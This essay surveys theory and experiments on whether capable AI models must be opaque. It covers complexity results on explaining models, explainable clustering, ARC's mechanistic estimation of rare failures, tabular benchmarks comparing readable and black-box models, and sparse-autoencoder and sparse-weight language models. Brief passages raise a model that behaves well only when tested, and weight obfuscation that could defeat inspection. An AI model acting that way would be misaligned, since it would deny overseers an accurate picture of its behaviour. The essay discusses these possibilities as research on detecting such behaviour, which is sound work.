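A model that takes 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs, and an explanation that disagrees with it on only one of them would be good enough for almost any purpose. Under Rao's error-complexity trade-off, the worst error of a much simpler explanation is at least as large as the smallest possible change in the model's output. For a yes-or-no model, this means the explanation is entirely wrong on some input, which already follows from the first theorem. If the output can be any real number, the smallest possible change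 is zero, so the trade-off sets no limit on how small the error can be.

A lower limit on how often explanations fail would be more useful. Rao offers one for random functions, such as a table that assigns a coin toss to each combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. The table has 1,048,576 entries, and Rao's theorem states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of its entries. That is too strong, because an explanation that stores three quarters of the table and answers "no" to everything else is wrong on only about an eighth. The argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, but a trained model is very different from a random table, because its answers follow patterns, without which it couldn't handle new cases.

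Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with their inputs. One way to explain such a function is to divide the space of inputs into small boxes and list one output for each. For an error of at most 0.1 and a typical degree of smoothness, 64 boxes are enough for two inputs, but ten inputs take about a trillion. Rao concludes that explanations of models with many inputs must be enormous. This is true for some smooth functions but not all. For example, the average of ten numbers is a smooth function of ten inputs and can be explained in a few words.

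Rao argues that a local explanation, which covers only some region of inputs, can be far simpler than one for the whole model. For example, an income tax schedule may have seven bands with different rates, but someone in the middle of one band can predict the effect of a small pay rise from a single rate. A local explanation may be all a refused loan applicant needs, but it isn't enough for a safety team, because it leaves out what the model does outside the region, and the team may not know where the region ends.

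Like Legg's theorem, these results are about length, not difficulty. Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but programmers routinely make code longer to make it clearer. An explanation also doesn't have to be shorter than the model. If people could follow the model itself, it would be a perfect explanation of exactly the same length. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted capability, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The complexity gap theorem can't support this by itself, since one wrong input in 10<sup>30</sup> is a negligible error.

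### Answering one question about a model

People usually need an explanation of a single decision rather than of a whole model. A rejected applicant, for example, wants to know which facts led to the rejection, or what would have changed it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues expressed such questions as precise computational problems and worked out how hard each one is for decision trees, linear models and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs.

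One problem is to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other facts are. Suppose a lender's linear model adds 5 points for a steady job, 4 for owning a home, 3 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, subtracts 4 for a past default, and approves anyone with at least 7 points. An applicant with all four advantages and no default scores 13. If we knew nothing about her, her score could be as low as −4. Learning that she has a steady job raises this minimum to 1, learning that she also owns a home raises it to 5, and learning that she has never defaulted raises it to 9, which guarantees approval. No two facts would be enough. A program can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the facts by how many points each could change, then adding them, largest first, until they guarantee the result. This takes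 a moment even with thousands of facts.

For a decision tree, the same problem is NP-hard. A set of facts guarantees approval if it blocks every path that ends in refusal, so the program has to find the smallest set that does this. It can easily check a proposed set by going through the paths one at a time, but finding the smallest may require trying a huge number of combinations. With a neural network, even the check is hard. If a proposed set leaves 50 facts unspecified, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> ways to fill them in, and no known method can quickly confirm, for every network, that none of them leads to refusal.

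In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz (2024) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that settles the answer for every possible applicant, not just one. This problem is easy for trees and hard for linear models, the reverse of the single-applicant case. A feature can be left out of a linear model's set only if it never changes the answer, which means that no combination of the other features brings the total close enough to the threshold. Checking this is much like the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given target. In the table, "hard" means that no method is fast on every case unless P = NP.

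| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the answer in this case? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | hard | fast | hard, even to check |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown facts give a yes? | fast | hard | hard |
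| Which features are enough to settle every case? | fast | hard | hard |

Neural networks are the hardest to explain in these results, which gives the third step of the claim some real support. But the results concern worst-case guarantees, and people often need less. The answers along a tree's path already form a sufficient reason, though not always the smallest one. The puzzle for linear models is hard only when the weights have many digits. With weights such as 5 and 4, a program can list every total that can occur. For a network, someone could fill in the open facts at random a few thousand times and find that 99.9% of the results are approvals, which would satisfy most applicants. The strict definition also counts combinations that never occur, such as a retired applicant who is under twenty.

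The table also compares types of model, not models that do the same job. A network with about 100 units can decide whether an odd number of 100 facts are true, but a decision tree needs a separate endpoint for each of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations. Even a method that is fast relative to the size of that tree would never finish in practice. The results therefore don't show that replacing a network with a tree would reduce the computation needed to explain its answers.

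### An exact price for a readable form

For one narrow task, theorists have worked out almost exactly how much worse the result can get when it has to be transparent. The task is clustering, or sorting data into k groups without being told what the groups are. In k-medians clustering, each group has a centre, and a data point's cost is the sum of the differences between its features and the centre's. The aim is to minimise the total cost. Michal Moshkovitz, Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, asked how much this total rises if a small decision tree has to define the groups. The tree has exactly k endpoints, and each branch point compares one feature with a fixed number, as in "is income above 30,000?". The price of explainability is the largest possible ratio, across all datasets, of the best such tree's cost to the cost of the best unrestricted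 clustering.

Suppose 200 people answer a survey of 100 yes-or-no questions. Half of them answer no to all but one question, and the other half answer yes to all but one. Within each half, everyone's exception is a different question. The obvious two groups have "all no" and "all yes" as their centres. Each person differs from their centre on one answer, so the total number of differences is 200. A tree with two endpoints can split people on only one question, say question 7. The two people whose exception is question 7 then land in the wrong group, where each differs from the centre on 99 answers. The other 198 people still differ on one answer each, so misplacing 1% of the people almost doubles the total, to 198 + 198 = 396.

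Anupam Gupta, Madhusudhan Reddy Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the price for k-medians is at most 1 + H(k − 1), where H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For two groups this bound is 2, which the survey nearly reaches. It is about 3.83 for ten groups and only about 8.5 for a thousand. A simple method achieves the bound on average. It starts with the centres of an unrestricted clustering and makes random cuts, keeping only those that separate centres still grouped together, until each centre has its own endpoint. Gupta and his colleagues also constructed cases in which every tree costs about ln k times the optimum when k is large, so no method could do much better on all data. In the more popular k-means version, which squares the distances, the price can grow at least in proportion to k.

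These ratios are for the most awkward data, and the ratios for ordinary data may be much lower. If the groups differ clearly on even one feature, a single cut can separate them exactly. The survey is awkward because no single question separates the groups cleanly, and because a misplaced person is far from the centre of the wrong group. A slightly larger tree can place everyone correctly by asking two questions, plus a third if the first two answers disagree, and going by the majority. This works because each person gives only one answer that is unusual for their group. The larger tree has six endpoints instead of two, and a person can still read it at a glance. Much of the extra error in this example therefore comes from the strict limit on the tree's size. The example also has little to do with opacity, since "mostly no" and "mostly yes" already described the groups clearly without a tree.

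### Programs built to resist explanation

A language model has no such tidy alternative, so the question is whether an explanation of its weights exists and whether anyone could find it. Cryptography gives reason for pessimism. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody with realistic compute can tell which of two programs it came from, provided the two are the same size and always give the same outputs. Most cryptographers believe this is possible, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. The Center accepts that analysing a network's weights would be hopeless if someone had scrambled them this way.

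A scrambled program may still have a short, clear explanation in its original code, but nobody can recover that code. So no method can explain every program from its code alone using little compute. Whether this matters for trained networks depends on whether training produces anything similar. Known obfuscation methods make programs enormously larger and slower, so a system with limited compute could hardly use them. Training might still produce a form of obfuscation that needs less compute, and no theorem rules that out.

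The Center is betting that when a network behaves in a surprising way, there is an explanation. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Similarly, a trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and the Center thinks something about the trained network's structure must explain this.

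The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits of simple logic gates. The circuits are reversible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs, and have 3n bits of input and output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output ending the same way, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of none is less than 1 in 10<sup>444</sup>. Some circuits have the property anyway for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

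According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, then accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The advice is weaker than a proof because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of these, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. That equality would mean roughly that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof.

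Researchers also disagree about the idea behind the weaker conjecture, that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center reports that some of the researchers it has talked to share this intuition and others do not. It suspects that nobody could prove the conjecture even if it were true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, this is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a system, but if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

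To bring the conjecture closer to AI, they looked for random networks that could replace the circuits. They showed that very wide networks give almost unrelated outputs for different inputs if the function each unit applies to its sum has an average output of zero. The usual function, which replaces negative values with zero, doesn't meet this condition unless the network subtracts about 0.4 from each result. These networks are still random, and nobody has stated an equally precise and widely accepted version of the conjecture for trained networks.

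### Predicting behaviour from the weights

The Center wants explanations so that it can estimate how often a model would do something terrible. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the bad outcomes, but this fails for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to see one case. Someone who knew how the conditions combine could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

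A mechanistic estimate is deduced from a network's weights, not from its behaviour on sample inputs. It relies on heuristic arguments, which give a best guess without proving it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any digit is computed, the best guess is 4.5 for each and 90 for their sum. A proof that the digit for the square root of 101 is 5 changes the estimated sum to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The paper compares an estimator to a program that checks proofs, because the estimator takes arguments that someone else has found and works out what they imply.

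The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, which concerns how accurate such estimates could be. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in about the same time. An explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the average, so the full version adds a randomly chosen context and requires the algorithm to do well across contexts. Another version requires that finding the explanation take at most about as long as training the network. That would roughly double the computation needed, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

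The principle is not yet a mathematical statement, because the Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, but its structure suggests an average output of zero. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so its estimated average would stay close to zero. This caution makes sense for a system that may behave well only when someone is testing it, though it would be absurd for an opinion poll.

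Even if the principle is true, it would not make networks readable. The explanations are meant for algorithms, and the Center expects they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm might use such an explanation to detect that a model causes a disaster once in a billion runs, without anyone understanding why. By the definition of opacity used here, the model would be as opaque as before, though people would have less reason to worry about it.

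### What works for random networks

The first firm result came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied plain layered networks with random weights and the same number of units, called the width, in every layer. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

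Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The simplest version tracks little more than the average value of each unit. The next also tracks how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order versions do the same for groups of three or four, which is more accurate but takes much more computation. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a large enough width, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width, if the user wants a fairly precise answer. The proof covers networks whose units apply a polynomial to their sums, but the tests used the standard function.

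At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. With the same computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million to within 30%, while a sampler would almost always have seen no cases. However, the comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on overhead that better programming might remove.

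Wu and colleagues don't know whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the user wants more and more precision. They conjecture that the error of the third-order version grows at most with the cube of the number of layers divided by the width. If they are right, going from 2 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this upper limit on the error by 4,096.

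A public contest soon tested such a case. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center allowed any method but predicted that the best possible ones would avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers and a width of 256. In *A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026), the contestant jamesrahenry reviewed the published entries and found that improved forms of sampling had done best. The third-order method's advantage over plain sampling had shrunk from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. One team cut the method's error by 77% with a much better way to compress what it keeps track of, but the error was still about eight times that of running a carefully spaced set of inputs through the network. The next phase used networks with 16 layers and a width of 1,024. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes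 an entry in that phase that combined three parts mechanistic estimate with one part sampling.

These results are a setback for the methods but don't refute the principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist. Depth may also not be the main obstacle for language models. GPT-3 has 96 layers with a width of 12,288, the same depth-to-width ratio as a network with 2 layers and a width of 256. But GPT-3 is a different kind of network and, more importantly, it is trained.

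Training is the hardest open case. The method works on random weights because they are rarely coordinated, so the effects it leaves out tend to be small. Training adjusts the weights together, which can make those effects important. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because its weights were no longer random. They still conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match any other kind, given a record of how the weights came about, though they acknowledge that this is bold. It would mean, for example, that someone could work out how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

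The Center proposes to address both training and the threat of obfuscation by watching the network as it trains and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before it becomes tangled with the rest. Its researchers have made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final weights are trained. But they don't yet have a general way to recognise structure or write it down, and *A Mike's-Eye View* says they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

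## Interpretable and black-box models compared on tables of data

We need experiments to find out how much accuracy people give up in practice when they insist on a readable model, because theorems about the hardest cases don't measure it. The easiest experiments use tables of data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column records one fact about it. Researchers train readable and black-box models on some of the rows and compare how well they predict an outcome, such as default, for the rest.

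### A three-rule model against COMPAS

The best-known argument that models can be readable with little loss of accuracy comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict, particularly for tables whose columns have a natural meaning. On such data, she writes, complicated models such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees often do no better than much simpler ones. She complains that people take the conflict for granted, citing a diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that plots accuracy against explainability with no data behind it and no numbers on its axes.

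Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. CORELS, a program her group helped write, searches data for the best short list of rules. Its list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

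COMPAS is secret but not complicated, so this comparison doesn't show that a short list can match a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison does show that 130 facts predicted reoffending no better than age, sex and number of prior offences. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) gives better evidence. It reviews earlier studies of reoffending and finds that simple models did as well as real black boxes, and better than people.

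A long list of inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If staff filling in a 130-question survey get 1% of the answers wrong, about 73% of the surveys will contain at least one error.

A second case is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well, and her team won a prize with one. She also thinks that contests on a fixed table miss the main benefit of readability. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data, which included cable records from the 1890s.

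### Why a simple model might be among the best

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Rudin's group, suggests that readers might find it "absolutely magical" that simple, accurate models exist for so many real datasets. Rudin explains this using the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one. Many different models may be nearly tied because outcomes are partly unpredictable and data are limited. If the set is large, she argues, it probably includes a simple model.

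Suppose a table has three yes-or-no columns, which record whether a person is under 25, has prior arrests and has a job. There are eight types of people. A model predicts "arrest" or "no arrest" for each type, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible models. Suppose the table has 100 people of each type, and the simple rule "predict an arrest if there are prior arrests" matches the more common outcome for six of the eight types, while the best model matches it for all eight.

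If 95 of every 100 people have the more common outcome for their type, the best model predicts the wrong outcome for 5% of people. Any other model makes 90 more errors among the 800 people for each type on which it disagrees with the best model, so none comes within 10 percentage points of it. The simple rule disagrees on two types, so it is wrong for 27.5% of people.

If only 55 of every 100 people have the more common outcome, the best model is wrong about 45% of people, and each disagreement with it adds only 10 errors. The simple rule is now wrong about 47.5% and is one of 37 models within 2.5 points of the best. The two exceptions it misses may be due to chance, since a fair coin comes up heads at least 55 times in 100 about 18% of the time.

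The example also shows a limit of the argument. The simple rule does nearly as well as the best model because the outcome is so hard to predict that no model does well. When the columns almost determine the outcome, a model that misses part of the pattern makes many more errors than the best model.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that Rudin gives no rigorous reason to expect these sets to be large, or to expect large ones to contain simple models. A different pattern in the same table shows how a large set could lack simple models. Suppose arrest is the more common outcome for exactly those people with an odd number of "yes" entries. In the noisy version, 37 models are still within 2.5 points of the best, but every rule that uses only one column now disagrees with the best model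 on four types and is wrong about half the people, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Even if a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find, and finding the best decision tree is NP-hard. CORELS found the best rule list for Broward County in less than a minute, but it won't be that quick on every table. Crook and colleagues therefore suggest treating development time as part of the trade-off between performance and explainability. With a fixed amount of time, builders may have to choose between the two, while more time may improve both. They add that a fair comparison would give engineers as long to explain a black box as to design a readable model.

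### Whether people understand the readable models

All these comparisons assume that people find a small tree or a short formula easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested that assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained two readable and two black-box types of model to predict which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and the value of houses in King County, Washington. Participants saw the details of a student or a house and had to guess the model's prediction, or say which feature had affected it most.

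The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model, and people working with black boxes got the best scores on both tasks. Despite detailed instructions, participants who saw a decision tree diagram often named the top question as the most important feature, whether or not it was. The models were about equally accurate on general measures. The black boxes did better only on measures specific to the problem, such as how many of the top 25% of flagged cases were correct. That measure matters if, for example, a school can tutor only a quarter of its students.

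The study is good evidence that people won't necessarily understand a readable model in a short session. But guessing a model's answer is different from knowing why it gives that answer, and Bell and colleagues note that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. An analyst could check every branch of a small tree for mistakes in an afternoon, but could not do the same for a neural network.

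### Additive models and the cost of training

A generalized additive model is a readable form with more flexibility than a short rule list. It gives each column its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f<sub>1</sub>(column 1) + f<sub>2</sub>(column 2) + …

A doctor could look at the curve for age, for instance, and see where risk begins to rise. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version that builds the curves from many small corrections, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It can also include terms for pairs of columns, which people can view as coloured grids. It can't represent a pattern that depends on three columns together, such as the odd-number rule above.

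In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on such data, so a readable model may be less accurate on some tables but doesn't have to be. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a smaller comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks from drug research. Black boxes that combine many models were the most accurate, but the readable models were only slightly less accurate.

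Some readable models take much more compute to train than others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables. It included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, but it does compare training times. The usual method grows a decision tree one question at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point. GOSDT instead searches for the best small tree as a whole. Its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train. The more flexible readable methods, including EBMs, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simplest ones.

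The extra computation was small in absolute terms, because every final model had to finish training within 300 seconds on a single processor core. Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, extra time for analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model. That is convincing for a court or hospital with a modest amount of tabular data. But finding the best small decision tree is NP-hard, so the computation required may rise steeply on bigger problems, and a builder short of training compute will get a large tree sooner than a small one.

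Billa and colleagues also found that symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did very well on small tables but less well, compared with the other methods, on larger ones. Longer training didn't help. They suspect that the method's strong preference for short formulas kept it from using the finer patterns that a large table can reveal.

### Why the gap is small on one table and huge on another

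Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested several models on seven tables, and the gap between readable models and black boxes varied widely from table to table. The results below are for three of the tables. Logistic regression multiplies the value in each column by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. XGBoost is a black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. XNNTab is the paper's own model.

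| Table | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Covertype (forest type) | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Car (ratings of cars) | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

A perfect score is 1. The score gives every category equal weight, so a model that fails on the rare ones gets a low score even if most of its answers are right.

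The task in Adult is to predict whether a person has a high income from facts such as age, education and marital status. Most of these facts shift the prediction in a consistent direction (more education usually means a higher income), so a weighted sum captures most of the pattern. People with the same recorded facts also earn very different amounts, which is probably why even XGBoost reaches only 0.815. Adult therefore resembles the noisy version of the arrest example, in which a complicated model gains little over a simple one.

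The task in Covertype is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land from features such as elevation, slope and soil. XGBoost's score suggests that these features nearly determine the answer. But a feature's effect can depend on another feature, since a soil that suits one species in a valley may suit a different species higher up. Logistic regression has to give the soil the same weight at every elevation. Covertype has 581,012 rows, about 12 times as many as Adult, which gives a flexible model enough data to learn such combinations.

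A poor result for one readable model may not apply to others. On the Car dataset, logistic regression scores 0.358 and a decision tree scores 0.932. The ratings in Car come from written rules about price, safety and similar features, and a decision tree is also a set of rules.

XNNTab is meant to make a neural network readable. Once the network is trained, a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to re-express the first network's internal numbers as features that each have a single meaning. A program then looks for a short rule to describe the rows on which each feature is strongly active. The model's answer is a weighted sum of the features. One rule for the Adult dataset picks out unmarried people with less than a certain level of education and a capital gain of at most 8,028. It covers 76% of the rows on which its feature is strongly active, so it only partly describes the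 feature.

Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but they acknowledge that the rules come after training, that some features have no rule, and that decisions get harder to read as more features are active. An average decision uses about 3 features on a table of spam emails, 29 on Adult and 115 on Covertype. With about two conditions per rule, a reader following one Covertype decision would have to weigh some 250 conditions. The method comes from earlier work on language models, which have far more to represent.

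### A readable rule that depends on an unreadable network

The strongest black-box models for tables are now foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables. Given some rows of a new table with their outcomes, they predict the outcomes for other rows without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one of them, TabICLv2, with many other models in 386 tests from four collections of tables. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

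| Model | CC-18 (69 tables) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (black box) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL<sup>3</sup> | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CatBoost (black box) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

CatBoost belongs to the same family as XGBoost. EBMs trail CatBoost by only about 1 percentage point across all the tests, which fits Rudin's view. They trail TabICLv2 by about 3.5 points, so the newest black boxes are modestly ahead again. The gap looks wider when the task is to predict a number. On 119 such tables, the typical error as a fraction of the spread in the true values was 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for EBMs. The classification tests used at most 1,600 training rows per table, which probably helped the simpler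 models.

The researchers built TICL<sup>3</sup> to be both accurate and interpretable. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beats CatBoost in 266 of the 386 tests. TICL first fits one linear rule to TabICLv2's predictions for the training rows. For each new case, it then uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar rows, and fits a second linear rule to the errors the first one makes on them. Its answer is the sum of the two rules. A loan applicant might learn that her score started at 0.5, gained 0.2 for her income and lost 0.3 for her debts.

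Unlike most explanations of black boxes, those numbers actually produce her score. But the next applicant gets a different rule. If debt lowers his score by only 0.1, the reason is which rows the network treated as similar to his and what it predicted for them, and nobody can read that. Eisenberg and colleagues say that the contributions don't explain the choice of rows or the fitted weights. Even a column with a weight of zero may have affected the answer by changing which rows the network picked.

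On ten of the tables, the shared linear rule alone was right 76.13% of the time, and the network's correction based on similar rows raised this substantially, to 89.90%. A faster version prepares a set of rules in advance and blends them for each case. In 43.8% of real cases, all the weights in the blended rule were zero, so the explanation was blank and the answer depended only on how the network had blended the rules.

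They also ran four tests on artificial data, where they knew which columns had produced each outcome. TICL<sup>3</sup> averaged 0.54 out of 1 for identifying the right columns. LIME, a method that explains a black box by probing it from outside, averaged 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. The comparison isn't quite direct, because LIME's explanations play no part in the predictions, but it shows that an exact explanation of a prediction can still be a poor guide to what drives the outcome.

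So TICL<sup>3</sup> mostly moves the opacity from the final sum to the choice of rule. Like other local explanations, the rule may be enough for an applicant, who can check the arithmetic and object to an absurd weight, but not for a safety team.

*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* adapts a neural network for tables so that people can see the separate effect of each column, and finds that the adapted network can match black boxes. However, separate effects leave out what the columns do in combination, and the black boxes gained most from those combinations on Covertype.

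### Beyond small models and meaningful columns

Some of the models that count as interpretable in these comparisons are too large to read in practice. Elhadri and colleagues class the single decision tree that scored 0.844 on Covertype as fully interpretable, but they allowed it up to 20 levels, enough for more than a million endpoints. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to 6 levels, or at most 64 endpoints, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of branch points and endpoints. A 6-level tree would be a fairer test of a readable model on Covertype, but the XNNTab paper gives no score for one.

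People also do much of the work before any model is trained, by choosing the columns. Someone has to decide that "number of prior offences" is worth recording and extract it from police files. In the comparisons, both kinds of model are given the finished columns. A photograph can also be treated as a table, with a column for each pixel, but "pixel 40,312 is dark" means nothing by itself, and a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Crook and colleagues argue that in images and language the features that matter are often too subtle to define or too numerous to write down, and point out that simpler methods fell short there despite decades of research.

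Rudin accepts that neural networks are much more accurate on images, but believes people can make them easier to interpret without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of photographs it learned from. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. But training also determines what counts as a resemblance, so, as with TICL<sup>3</sup>, people can see which examples the network relied on but not why it treats them as similar to the new one.

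Finally, each of these tasks involves a single question that the builders knew in advance, while flexible capability includes tasks that nobody planned for. Of the models compared here, the foundation models come closest to that flexibility. A single TabICLv2 network can make predictions for hundreds of unrelated tables, whereas an analyst has to train a new EBM for each one. TabICLv2 was also the most accurate model in the 386 tests and is one of the hardest to interpret.

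## Language models built to be readable, and what that costs

Language models are a better test of flexible capability than models for tabular data, since one model can summarise a contract, fix a program and explain a joke. If a readable language model needs little more compute than an equally capable opaque one, the claim that flexible capability requires opacity is much weaker. A few groups have now built language models to be readable, and their results allow rough estimates of the extra compute required.

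The usual measure of a language model's ability is its loss. The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the loss is high if the actual next token had a low one. Loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that loss in a series of ordinary language models was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.06. At that rate, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by only about 15%, so a readable model with slightly higher loss may be only as good as an ordinary model trained with a small fraction of the compute.

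### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out of GPT-4

In 2024, OpenAI researchers used this way of counting to test how well a readable description could replace part of GPT-4. A language model represents each token at each layer as a list of thousands of numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, as XNNTab does for tables, to re-express each list as a few active features out of 16 million. Each feature has a fixed pattern of numbers, and adding up the active features' patterns, each multiplied by the feature's strength, approximates the original list. People can then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

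In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers replaced GPT-4's internal state with a sparse autoencoder's approximate copy and ran the rest of the network on it. The resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Earlier work had used a more flattering measure, which compares the damage from the copy with the damage from replacing the internal state with zeros. Zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor copy scores well. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, but 10 with zeros and 2.3 with the copy. The copy has then "recovered" 96% of the loss, although by the relation above, going from 2.0 to 2.3 is like losing nine tenths of the training compute.

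GPT-4's owner can run the intact model instead of this damaged version and use the features only to interpret it. This preserves the model's ability but leaves much unexplained. Better copies may not solve this problem. Madsen and colleagues cite research from 2026 that found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features, and that random versions did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests.

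### Networks with almost all weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 remained. They limited the weights to keep training from spreading one concept over many units, which is harder when each unit has only a few connections.

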